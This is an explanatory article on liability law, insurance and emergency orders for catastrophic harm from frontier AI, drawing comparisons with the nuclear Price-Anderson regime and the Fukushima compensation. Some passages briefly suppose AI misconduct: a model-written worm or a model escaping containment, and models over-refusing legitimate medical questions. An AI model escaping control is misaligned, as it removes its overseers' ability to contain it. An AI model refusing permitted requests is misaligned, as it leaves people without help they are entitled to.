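# Criminal and civil liability for catastrophic harm from advanced AI, and emergency powers to stop it

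## Liability, crime and emergency orders: the basic law and why catastrophe strains it

Liability law determines who must pay, and who can be punished, if an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system causes catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm means mass death or injury, or damage of around a billion dollars or more, although each statute sets its own threshold. The most likely defendants are frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Emergency powers let a government order a company to stop immediately, before anyone has proved a case against it.

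Little of this law mentions AI. Judges developed most of it for other kinds of accidents, and legislatures added special regimes for a few industries, such as nuclear power, whose accidents could cost more than any defendant owns. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan (2026) concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of civil liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today.

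### Negligence

Negligence is a tort, a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for money or a court order. The person suing (the plaintiff) must prove duty, breach, causation and damage, each to the civil standard of "more likely than not".

Duty means the defendant owed the plaintiff reasonable care. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that everyone owes this duty by default to the people their activities foreseeably endanger, so frontier developers already owe it. Breach means the defendant took less than reasonable care. Causation means this lack of care, and not just the defendant's business in general, produced the injury. Damage means the plaintiff suffered a kind of loss that courts compensate.

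One of their hypothetical cases shows how the elements apply. Researchers at a company test a new model by prompting it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a hole in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The machines' owners would have to show that a reasonable company would have contained the test better, and that better containment would have stopped the worm from escaping. Compensation for lost business is harder to get, because negligence law compensates purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. A factory that stood idle because its supplier's computers had failed might get nothing, and in a large cyberattack such losses could make up much of the total.

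The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk, and a federal appeals court had to decide whether its owner should have kept a man on board. Judge Learned Hand weighed the burden of the precaution (B) against the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent when B < P × L.

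Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so P has to stand for the reduction in probability. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2000) states that a precaution is justified if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose better containment costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a worm that would cause $1 billion of harm from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It prevents $5 million of expected harm, so a company that skips it is negligent.

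Juries seldom do this calculation. They hear a broad instruction about what a reasonably careful person would have done, and they look for benchmarks. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety practice as strong evidence of negligence, and often treat the breach of a safety statute as even stronger evidence. Compliance with regulations helps a defendant but does not, by default, rule out liability.

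### Strict liability and defective products

Under strict liability, the plaintiff need not prove a breach. The law professor Weil illustrates this in *Your AI Breaks It?* with a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from someone else's dynamite. The tiger's owner pays however careful he was, because keeping a tiger is an abnormally dangerous activity, meaning one that is uncommon and can badly hurt others even when done carefully. Weil also proposes punitive damages (money on top of compensation) against AI developers.

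The economic case for strict liability is that it discourages people from doing dangerous things too often. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) models an injurer who spends x on care, where p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care and h is the harm. The total cost to society, x + p(x)h, is lowest at x\*. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for any harm, so they bear this total cost and choose x\*. Under negligence, the injurer also chooses x\* if courts set the standard of care there, because taking less care would make them liable for the harm. But a careful injurer then pays only x\* each time they engage in the activity, and victims bear the remaining expected harm, p(x\*)h. Because the activity costs the injurer less than it costs society, the injurer does too much of it.

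Weil argues that no known precaution may prevent some frontier AI failures, so a court could not point to anything the developer should have done differently. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing courts that have treated the decision to go ahead with an activity as careless in itself. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. This reasoning answers Weil well when the danger is known, but less well when nobody has yet measured a model's dangers.

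Few courts seem likely to class AI development with dynamite as abnormally dangerous. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe judges as hesitant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities and generally unwilling to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their control. The Third Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law, also excludes activities in common use, which could come to include AI development as dangerous capabilities tend to spread from one developer to the next. The institute is drafting principles for AI in a separate project, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Ramakrishnan objects mainly on policy grounds. A developer that had to pay whenever a user misused an answer about safe doses of a medicine would train its model to refuse the question, which would hurt the many people who ask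 for good reasons.

Product liability, a maker's liability for harm from a defective product, mixes strict rules with negligence-like ones. Lawyers distinguish three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one unit that departs from the maker's own design, such as a cracked bolt.
- A design defect makes the whole product line unsafe. Courts either weigh its risks and benefits, usually against a feasible alternative design, or ask whether it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.
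- A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger they needed to know of.

Manufacturing defects rarely arise with AI models, because every copy of a model has the same weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), so a fault in one copy is present in all of them. Plaintiffs can still bring design and warning claims, and Ramakrishnan regards the usual tests for both as close to negligence. Most states have not settled whether software counts as a product.

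For catastrophes, the larger gap is that product liability covers only things that somebody has sold or distributed. If a spy steals a model's weights, or a model escapes while the developer is using it internally, there has been no sale. Negligence law still applies in both cases.

Each of the fifty states has its own version of these rules. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer for the research organisation RAND, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) warn developers that the rules vary by state and that juries are unpredictable. They expect a single large-scale harm to produce many separate suits.

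### How a company commits a crime

In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than in civil cases, and the sentence can include prison. For most serious offences, the prosecutor must also prove mens rea, a guilty state of mind. From most to least blameworthy, this may be purpose, knowledge, recklessness (consciously running an unjustifiable risk) or criminal negligence (a gross failure to notice one). Ordinary carelessness can make a company liable for damages but is rarely enough to convict it of a crime.

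A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute a person's state of mind to it. American federal courts do this readily under the doctrine of respondeat superior ("let the master answer"). A company is guilty of an offence that an employee committed within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the employee was junior or disobeyed instructions. The Supreme Court extended the doctrine to crime in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909).

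English courts traditionally required more before convicting a company. Under the identification rule, which the House of Lords applied in *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a company has a guilty mind only if someone who embodies its "directing mind and will" has one. In practice that means a director or very senior officer, so the fault of a Tesco store manager was not Tesco's. The rule favours large organisations, where the people who make the mistakes are many layers below the board. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open in 1987 and capsized, 193 people died. The manslaughter prosecution of its operator failed in 1990 because prosecutors could not show that any single directing mind had the necessary fault.

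Parliament eventually responded with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. Under the Act, an organisation commits an offence if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care to the person who died. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what can reasonably be expected in the circumstances. Senior management's failings must be a substantial element of the breach, but no individual has to be guilty of an offence. For economic crimes such as fraud, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 loosened the identification rule, so an organisation is also guilty if a senior manager commits the crime while acting within their authority.

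Respondeat superior and the identification rule both require a human who committed the offence, and after an AI catastrophe there may not be one. The 2007 Act fits better because it bases liability on bad management, but it covers only deaths. Courts can impose an unlimited fine and order the company to remedy the fault or publicise the conviction, but they cannot send anyone to prison under the Act. A company also cannot pay fines or damages larger than its assets.

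### Liability compared with regulation

Legislators can also try to prevent harm by setting safety rules in advance. Much later writing relies on the comparison of liability and regulation in Shavell (1983), *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984. Which method works better depends on four things: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay in full for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

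Liability works well where companies know more than regulators, because it lets companies choose the precautions. It is also usually cheap to administer, because courts deal only with accidents that happen. Where companies cannot pay damages or can avoid being sued, the threat of damages deters them less, and rules set in advance work better. Shavell thought that practice broadly followed this pattern, with liability governing everyday accidents and regulation governing large hazards to health and the environment.

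Frontier AI developers know far more about their models than any official does, which favours liability, but the harm could be very large and difficult to trace, which favours regulation. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that neither method is better in general and that the two together are usually better than either alone. Van der Merwe and colleagues take much the same view of AI, but would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one.

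### When the harm is larger than the company

A person who could not pay in full for the harm he might cause is, to some degree, "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observes that someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will behave as if the harm were $30,000, since that is the most he can lose.

If a company with $50 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion. But the company can pay at most $50 billion, so its expected payment is only $50 million. A precaution costing $200 million that halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm but reduce the company's expected payment by only $25 million, so a company that considered only its liability would reject it.

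Insurance does not solve this by itself. A fair premium for full cover would be $1 billion, of which $950 million would cover losses the company would never have borne. Shavell shows that a risk-neutral company in this position buys no cover, and that a risk-averse one buys it only if its assets exceed a certain level. This is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory.

Shavell also found that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, because a company that takes due care escapes liability altogether. Ramakrishnan relies on this in defending negligence for AI, and gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and chooses among three safety regimes.

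| Safety regime | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Cost plus expected harm to everyone | Cost plus the company's expected payment under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society is best off with the comprehensive regime, but under strict liability the company chooses the basic one, at $60 million. If the rule is instead negligence and courts treat the advanced regime as reasonable care, the company upgrades, because it can spend $50 million and owe nothing. But if courts demand the comprehensive regime, as the Hand formula implies they should, compliance costs $200 million and the company does better to keep the basic regime and risk liability. Negligence can therefore improve the company's level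 of care here, but only to a level well short of the right one.

Even that advantage is open to dispute. Shavell's 1986 model treats care as effort, but much of what AI developers do for safety costs money. MacMinn (2002) found in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* that strict liability can induce more care than negligence does when care costs money.

Insolvency can also make a company more reckless after the harm has occurred. A developer that knows it has caused ruinous harm, but has not yet lost in court, may bet everything on a risky new model that could earn enough to save it. Ramakrishnan calls this gambling for resurrection. Plaintiffs also cannot count on a judgment for even the full value of the company, because judges sometimes limit liability they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate". Weil accepts that some AI harms would be so large that no one could enforce a judgment.

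### Proof, misuse and delay

AI developers hold most of the evidence a plaintiff needs. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes safety measures, testing and governance at many AI laboratories as too opaque for outsiders to check safety claims or assign responsibility after a harm. Independent experts are also scarce, and many used to work for the companies or depend on them for access to models.

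Causation is especially hard to prove. A plaintiff who proves that the developer skipped a safety test must still prove that the test would have caught the fault and that the developer would have acted on the result. After a cyberattack, the victims may not be able to show which model the attacker used, particularly if anyone could download its weights and no company logged its use.

Judges have some ways around this. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court allowed an inference of causation where a careless act had raised the chance of a certain kind of accident and that kind of accident followed. Ramakrishnan would go further on breach and let a jury infer negligence from a flagrant malfunction alone. Neither approach stops a developer's own tests from becoming evidence against it, and knowledge of a danger can even lead to punitive damages. A company thinking only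 of lawsuits therefore has some reason not to look for dangers, yet society now depends heavily on these companies to find out what their models can do.

Many of the worst scenarios also involve a criminal who uses a model to attack others. The developer will argue that the criminal's act was an intervening cause that breaks the chain between its own carelessness and the harm. Modern courts tend to accept this argument only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and AI companies have publicly warned of such misuse for years. Florida's Supreme Court ruled similarly in *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which arose from a fatal anthrax attack, holding that whoever keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. But some courts have shielded gun makers from liability for foreseeable shootings because they thought such liability was bad policy. American courts may well split over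 AI in the same way.

Tort law is also slow. A claim can take several years, sometimes decades, to reach final judgment, and most claims settle without producing any precedent. Shavell (2012) shows that negligence law is cheaper to enforce than regulation because courts examine conduct only after harm occurs, so nobody has to inspect all the careful people. That saving is an advantage for ordinary harms but is worth little in a catastrophe. A court can grant an injunction, an order to stop, before any harm occurs, but in the United States the plaintiff must normally show that irreparable injury is likely, and the company again holds the evidence for that.

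### What an emergency order adds

An emergency order is a government command that takes effect at once, before the usual hearing or rulemaking. Its trigger is the event or finding that officials need before they can use the power, such as an "imminent danger". The order can stop a model from running, or a company from releasing one, within hours, but it does not compensate or punish anyone. It also works against a company that could never pay for the harm, because it does not depend on the company's assets.

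Officials who act before a hearing are more likely to make mistakes, because they have only partial information and have not heard from the party that could correct them. Suppose that switching off a widely used model costs its users and its developer $100 million a day, and that officials fear a $1 trillion catastrophe. By the logic of the Hand formula, a one-day halt is worthwhile if it has more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of averting the disaster. Officials who acted at just above those odds would be right to do so, even though the halt would avert nothing about 9,999 times out of 10,000. A false alarm can also do harm beyond the financial losses, since a hospital may be relying on the model, or a security team may be using it to repair the flaws that attackers are exploiting.

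Judges and regulators can both misjudge which precautions are worth taking, as the economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer assume in comparing lawsuits with regulation. But a judge has heard both sides and usually gives reasons. If an emergency order has a low trigger and requires no hearing, an official could also use it to punish a company for something unrelated to safety. The checks on an order therefore matter as much as its trigger: who must sign it, how soon it lapses, how quickly the company gets a hearing, and whether anyone pays for a mistaken halt. In the United States, constitutional limits also apply.

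Waiting a week for a hearing does little harm if the danger develops slowly, but it may be too long if someone is copying a dangerous model's weights, since no order to the developer can retrieve the copies.

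## Nuclear power: strict liability with a cap and an insurance pool

A nuclear accident can cost more than the company that owns the reactor is worth. The US law for this, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, caps what the industry owes for one accident and makes the owner of every large reactor help pay for an accident at any of them. Writers on AI liability often borrow from the Act, and *Catastrophic Liability* calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI.

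### Why reactors needed a special law

Congress allowed private companies to own reactors in 1954, but insurers could not price the risk because commercial reactors had no accident record. A 1957 government study, WASH-740, estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. American insurers pooled their money and offered $60 million of cover per reactor, less than 1 per cent of the estimated property damage.

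Manufacturers also had reason to stay away, because General Electric or Westinghouse would be paid once for a reactor, but people hurt by a faulty part could sue decades later for everything the company owned. Industry representatives told Congress that companies would leave the field unless it limited their liability. Congress wanted to remove this barrier and guarantee money for victims, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

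The companies that threatened to leave also stood to gain from the cap, so their threats are weak evidence. The industry's trade association was still making the same argument in 2021, when it told the Department of Energy that contractors would be much less likely to take part without the Act's protection (Nuclear Energy Institute, 2021). The insurers' behaviour is better evidence, because they made money by selling cover and still offered no more than $60 million.

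The original cap was $560 million, made up of $60 million from insurers and a $500 million federal indemnity. In 1975 Congress began to replace the federal money with payments from the industry.

### Who pays, and how much

Each reactor site now carries $500 million of private liability insurance from a single pool, American Nuclear Insurers. If an accident costs more, the operator of every reactor in the scheme owes a retrospective premium, a payment due only after an accident, regardless of whose reactor failed. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) puts the maximum at about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5 per cent surcharge if the insurance and premiums together don't cover the damage.

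| Layer | Who pays | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | American Nuclear Insurers | one site | $0.5 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | owners of all 95 reactors | 95 × $158 million | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | owners of all 95 reactors | 95 × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | | about $16.3 billion |

The Congressional Research Service (2025) reaches the same total. Insurers provide only 3 per cent of it. Reactor owners promise to pay the rest, whoever's plant has the accident. A company with twenty reactors would owe more than $3 billion for a failure at someone else's plant, but it could spread the payments over several years because they are capped at about $25 million a year for each reactor.

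The cap rises with inflation every five years and falls when reactors close. Once payments pass 15 per cent of the fund, a federal court must approve a plan for which claims to pay first. Victims have no right to compensation above the cap. If damages exceed it, Congress has undertaken only to "thoroughly review" the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary, according to *Senate Report 109-99*.

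Lawyers call the American arrangement economic channelling. A victim can still sue the manufacturer or a contractor, but the operator's insurance and the industry fund pay the damages, whoever is liable. Most other nuclear countries use legal channelling, under which a victim can sue only the operator. Both methods free suppliers from the risk. They also save insurers from setting aside money for the same accident once for each company that a victim might sue.

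### What a victim has to prove

Victims of a nuclear accident may have to prove negligence, as in any other suit, unless the NRC declares the accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". To qualify, the accident must involve a substantial release of radiation beyond the site that has caused or will probably cause substantial damage there. The damage test is met, for example, if five people outside the site die or are hospitalized with radiation injuries within 30 days.

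Under a waiver that Congress added in 1966, the operator then loses its main defences. It can no longer argue that it took reasonable care or that the victim was partly to blame. It also cannot object that a claim is too late if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. The operator is therefore strictly liable, but only for large accidents. Victims must still prove that the radiation caused their injury, which is difficult for cancers that are also common among people who were not exposed.

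The scheme's largest test so far came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action for economic loss. According to the NRC, claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half of the first layer's coverage at the time.

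The NRC decided in 1980 that the release had been too small to count as an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the waiver never applied. About 2,000 people claimed that the radiation had made them ill. A federal judge dismissed their claims in 1996 for lack of evidence that they had received large enough doses, and the litigation ended in 2003. The scheme paid quickly for hotel bills and lost wages but handled disease claims about as slowly as ordinary tort law does. Reactor operators have never had to pay the retrospective premiums for any accident.

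### Is the cap constitutional, and what is it worth?

An environmental group, a labour union and people living near two plants that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina challenged the cap. They won at trial, where the judge held that $560 million bore no rational relation to the possible losses and that the cap would encourage carelessness.

The Supreme Court reversed this ruling in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). It treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which needs only a rational basis. It also found that the Act gave victims a fair substitute for their ordinary rights, because it provided an assured fund, a waiver of defences and Congress's undertaking to act if the fund ran out. The Court left open whether the Constitution requires any substitute at all. A law that gave AI victims a capped fund would therefore be easier to defend against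 a constitutional challenge than one that only shielded companies from liability.

The Court answered the concern about carelessness by pointing out that an operator would lose its own plant in a serious accident and that the NRC decides who may run a reactor. The NRC can also order a reactor to shut down immediately, before any hearing, if public safety requires it. The owner can then ask for a quick ruling on whether the order rests on adequate evidence rather than mere suspicion. In March 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. In May 2011 Japan's prime minister wanted the Hamaoka plant shut because of earthquake risk, but he had no power to order it. He asked the owner, which agreed within days.

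Critics call the cap a subsidy, because operators do not pay to insure the damage above it. Supporters reply that victims get an assured source of money, and perhaps get it faster than through ordinary lawsuits, as the Congressional Research Service (2018) records. Economists have tried to put a price on the uninsured part:

- Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated it at about $22 million per reactor per year under the rules of 1988.
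- Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected the calculation and arrived at about $2.3 million.
- The Congressional Budget Office (2008) put it at about $600,000.

For 95 reactors, that is between $57 million and $2.1 billion a year. The estimates differ so much because they depend on the chance and size of accidents that have never happened in the United States.

The NRC recommended in 2021 that Congress renew the Price-Anderson Act for 10 years rather than the usual 20, because new reactor designs were on the way, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Congress instead extended it in 2024 to the end of 2065.

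### Fukushima and unlimited liability

Japan's nuclear compensation law of 1961 also makes the operator strictly liable, but sets no cap. It uses legal channelling, so after the March 2011 tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant, victims could not sue General Electric or the other manufacturers. The law exempts operators from liability for damage caused by exceptionally grave natural disasters, but the government considered that the tsunami did not qualify. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had to pay in full, although its compulsory financial security for the site was only ¥120 billion.

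TEPCO had paid ¥11.7 trillion by March 2026 and expects the total to reach ¥13.8 trillion, according to findings by Japan's Board of Audit reported in 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). About two-thirds of the money went to evacuees, businesses and other victims, and most of the rest went to decontamination. At the June 2025 exchange rate, ¥11.7 trillion is about $81 billion, or five times the American cap. The Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe, guarantees less than the American cap. Its three layers total at least €1.5 billion, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

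Strict liability let TEPCO pay most of these claims without a trial. A government panel publishes guidelines on who should be paid and how much. When it widened them in December 2022, about 1.5 million people became eligible for more, and by March 2026 TEPCO had paid nearly 1.4 million of them. Thousands of people sued because they thought the guideline amounts were too low. *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026) counts more than 12,000 plaintiffs in dozens of cases. In the latest ruling, in September 2026, an Osaka court awarded some of the 221 evacuees who sued a total of about ¥90 million, out of ¥2.9 billion claimed. It found the state not liable, as the Supreme Court had in 2022.

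TEPCO could not have raised this money itself, so the government created a public body to pass state funds to it, and took control of the company in 2012. The state has issued the body ¥15.4 trillion in bonds, and TEPCO had received ¥11.5 trillion by March 2026. Repayment comes from TEPCO's profits, the eventual sale of its shares and an annual levy of ¥195 billion on all nuclear operators. The other companies pay about two-thirds of the levy. Japan introduced this charge on every operator for one operator's failure only after the accident, whereas the United States had legislated for one in advance.

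The Board of Audit calculates that the state will recover its money by fiscal year 2050 if everything goes to plan, and by 2065 if TEPCO's share price and special payments stay at current levels. The plan assumes an average sale price of ¥1,500 a share, but shares averaged ¥615 in fiscal 2025. Neither estimate includes the interest the state pays, which could soon exceed ¥100 billion a year.

TEPCO could pay only what it had, so "unlimited" liability did not make it bear the whole cost. But unlimited liability gave victims a claim to full compensation, which committed the government to finding the money. Under Price-Anderson, the same victims would have had a right to about a fifth of that compensation and a promise that Congress would review the matter.

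### The TEPCO executives

Public prosecutors declined to charge anyone over the Fukushima accident, but a citizens' panel forced a trial of three former TEPCO executives for professional negligence causing death and injury. The Tokyo District Court acquitted Tsunehisa Katsumata, Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto in 2019, and the High Court upheld the acquittals. The Supreme Court made the acquittals of Takekuro and Muto final in March 2025. Katsumata had died by then, as CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?* records.

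Shareholders also sued on behalf of the company, and in July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered the three men and a former president, Masataka Shimizu, to pay TEPCO about ¥13 trillion. It was the first ruling to require former TEPCO managers to pay compensation, according to Johnston (2022), *Former Tepco executives ordered to pay ¥13 trillion to company over Fukushima*. No individual could pay such a sum, so the judgment mattered mainly as a finding of fault.

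Both cases depended on a government earthquake assessment from 2002, which implied that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible. The District Court thought competent managers would have acted on it. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court ruled that the tsunami had not been foreseeable and cancelled the award, as JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reports. The shareholders, who had wanted ¥22 trillion, said they would appeal to the Supreme Court. Their lawyer Hiroyuki Kawai objected that by this reasoning no one could ever be liable for neglecting earthquake or tsunami safety, because predictions are still impossible, according to IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*.

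TEPCO paid trillions of yen for an accident that the courts treated as unforeseeable. Under a negligence rule it might have owed very little, which makes this the best real example supporting strict liability for poorly understood dangers. AI companies would find it harder than TEPCO's executives did to argue that an accident was unforeseeable, because they have published warnings about what their models might do.

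### Trout's proposals for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar bargain for frontier developers. They would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. As with an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, the defendant would lose most of its defences. Lawmakers would define these events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the kind of target (such as a power grid).

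A cap on liability usually weakens deterrence, but a company's assets already limit what it can pay. Trout would therefore set the cap well above the value of developers' assets and require them to insure up to it. The paper suggests that raising a cap far beyond $200 billion would not make developers more careful and would only discourage development. The developers that most underestimate the danger are also likely to move fastest and win the market. Compulsory insurance would counter this by charging them for the risk whether or not they believe in it.

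The more ambitious claim is that insurers would act as regulators. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers who inspect plants, and it sets premiums partly by what they find. In an ordinary market, an insurer that pays for safety research helps its rivals as much as itself, and one that makes too many demands loses customers. A single pool selling compulsory cover avoids both problems because it has no rivals and its customers must buy from it.

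Policyholders who jointly own their insurer also have reason to watch each other, since each pays for the others' accidents. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual that covers damage to the plants themselves, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and shares what it learns. After the Peach Bottom shutdown, the institute told the owner's board about warnings the company had not acted on, and the company's top executives lost their jobs.

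Reactor owners mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so they lost little by opening their plants to one another. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and guard their training methods, and a safety agreement among them could raise antitrust questions. Courts also usually judge negligence by industry practice, so a single insurer of a whole industry could reduce claims by keeping that practice lax, as Trout (2025) acknowledges in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Under strict liability, the insurer would save money only by reducing harm.

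The 2025 paper turns these ideas into a specific rule. A few frontier developers would have to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for catastrophes, including those that policies normally exclude, such as biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure. They could not use captives, insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent company. The government would encourage the developers to form a mutual and, if they failed to, would force insurers into a joint pool.

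Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm that would probably gain from such a rule, though it did not fund the research. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit a year for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and mostly to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. At those rates, $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, compared with about $1.1 million for a nuclear site with one reactor.

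The paper estimates that commercial insurers could provide one company with at most about $20 billion of cover. That is a tenth of the losses from a $200 billion catastrophe, and the proposed $2 billion mandate would compensate only 1 per cent of them. The case for the mandate therefore depends more on insurers preventing accidents than on what they would pay afterwards.

### The government as insurer of last resort

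*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government programme for disasters too large for any insurer. A developer would pay a fee equal to the expected harm before each large training run. For example, an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster would mean a fee of $100 million. Human extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so in that case the fee would work as a tax on risk. The government would use the revenue to match developers' spending on safety research.

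The federal government also charged fees for its old indemnity for reactors, but set them by multiplying a plant's power output by a fixed rate, so an operator could lower its fee only by building a smaller reactor. Trout wants fees that fall as a developer becomes safer, which requires estimating each risk.

The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers, who have a reason to play down the danger. The proposed safeguard is a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, then earns a bonus if their own answer is more common than the group predicted. If 30 per cent choose an answer that the group expected 20 per cent to choose, each of them earns a bonus of log(30/20), or about 0.4. People tend to give higher estimates of how common an opinion is when they hold it themselves, so respondents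 can usually expect the highest bonus from answering honestly. The government could also ignore a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee.

This method gives respondents a reason to be honest only if they expect most of the others to be honest, and Trout accepts that it needs more testing. Even if it works, it reveals only what experts believe. If they are all wrong about a new kind of model, the fee will be wrong too, and there is no record of past disasters to correct it.

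### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

AI's lack of an accident record matters less than it may seem, because nuclear insurers had none for reactors in 1957 either and worked from engineering models of how a plant could fail. But a reactor's physics is well understood and its design changes little over decades, while AI is changing quickly. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, so an insurer's model could be out of date before the policy expires. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff make a related objection based on cyber insurance, where insurers have struggled to tell safe companies from unsafe ones. Trout replies that insurers could still set prices by a company's size and sector, and could refuse to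 cover companies that skip basic precautions.

An AI fund would also have far fewer contributors. A $15 billion fund spread over 95 reactors costs at most $158 million per reactor. Split among five frontier developers, the same fund would cost each $3 billion, and a $200 billion fund would cost each $40 billion. The largest developers could afford $3 billion. Trout notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers without such a parent company could find it harder to pay.

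Retrospective premiums also assume the other members are still earning money after the accident. That assumption can fail. Japan had shut down all its reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima accident. After an AI catastrophe, a government might halt similar models at every developer, just when their premiums fell due. AI failures could also be correlated. Three providers account for more than 80 per cent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a single defect could harm thousands of businesses on the same day. An insurer can survive a large loss at one site more easily than moderate losses at all its customers at once.

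Channelling liability to the operator works for nuclear power because a reactor stays in one place and has one licensed operator. It works less well for AI models because anyone who steals or downloads a model's weights can run them anywhere, without a licence or insurance. Lawmakers could still hold the original developer liable, which would give it a strong reason to guard the weights. But a developer that had published its weights could do little about the risk afterwards, and insurers would be covering the conduct of strangers. The trigger for liability would also be harder to apply. Inspectors can measure radiation at a plant's fence, but no comparable instrument exists for AI, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident.

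### What insurers have done so far

Ordinary American property and liability policies all exclude nuclear accidents, but this causes victims little trouble because the Price-Anderson fund covers them. Insurers have begun to exclude AI as well, and no similar fund exists to cover its victims.

Until recently, most insurance policies did not mention AI. Brokers generally expected existing policies to cover the harms seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots, and courts tend to read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favour. Insurers call this exposure "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" losses that surprised them in the 2010s. Even under these policies, catastrophes were mostly uninsured. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts and the failure of critical infrastructure. The policies also limit the payout on any single claim.

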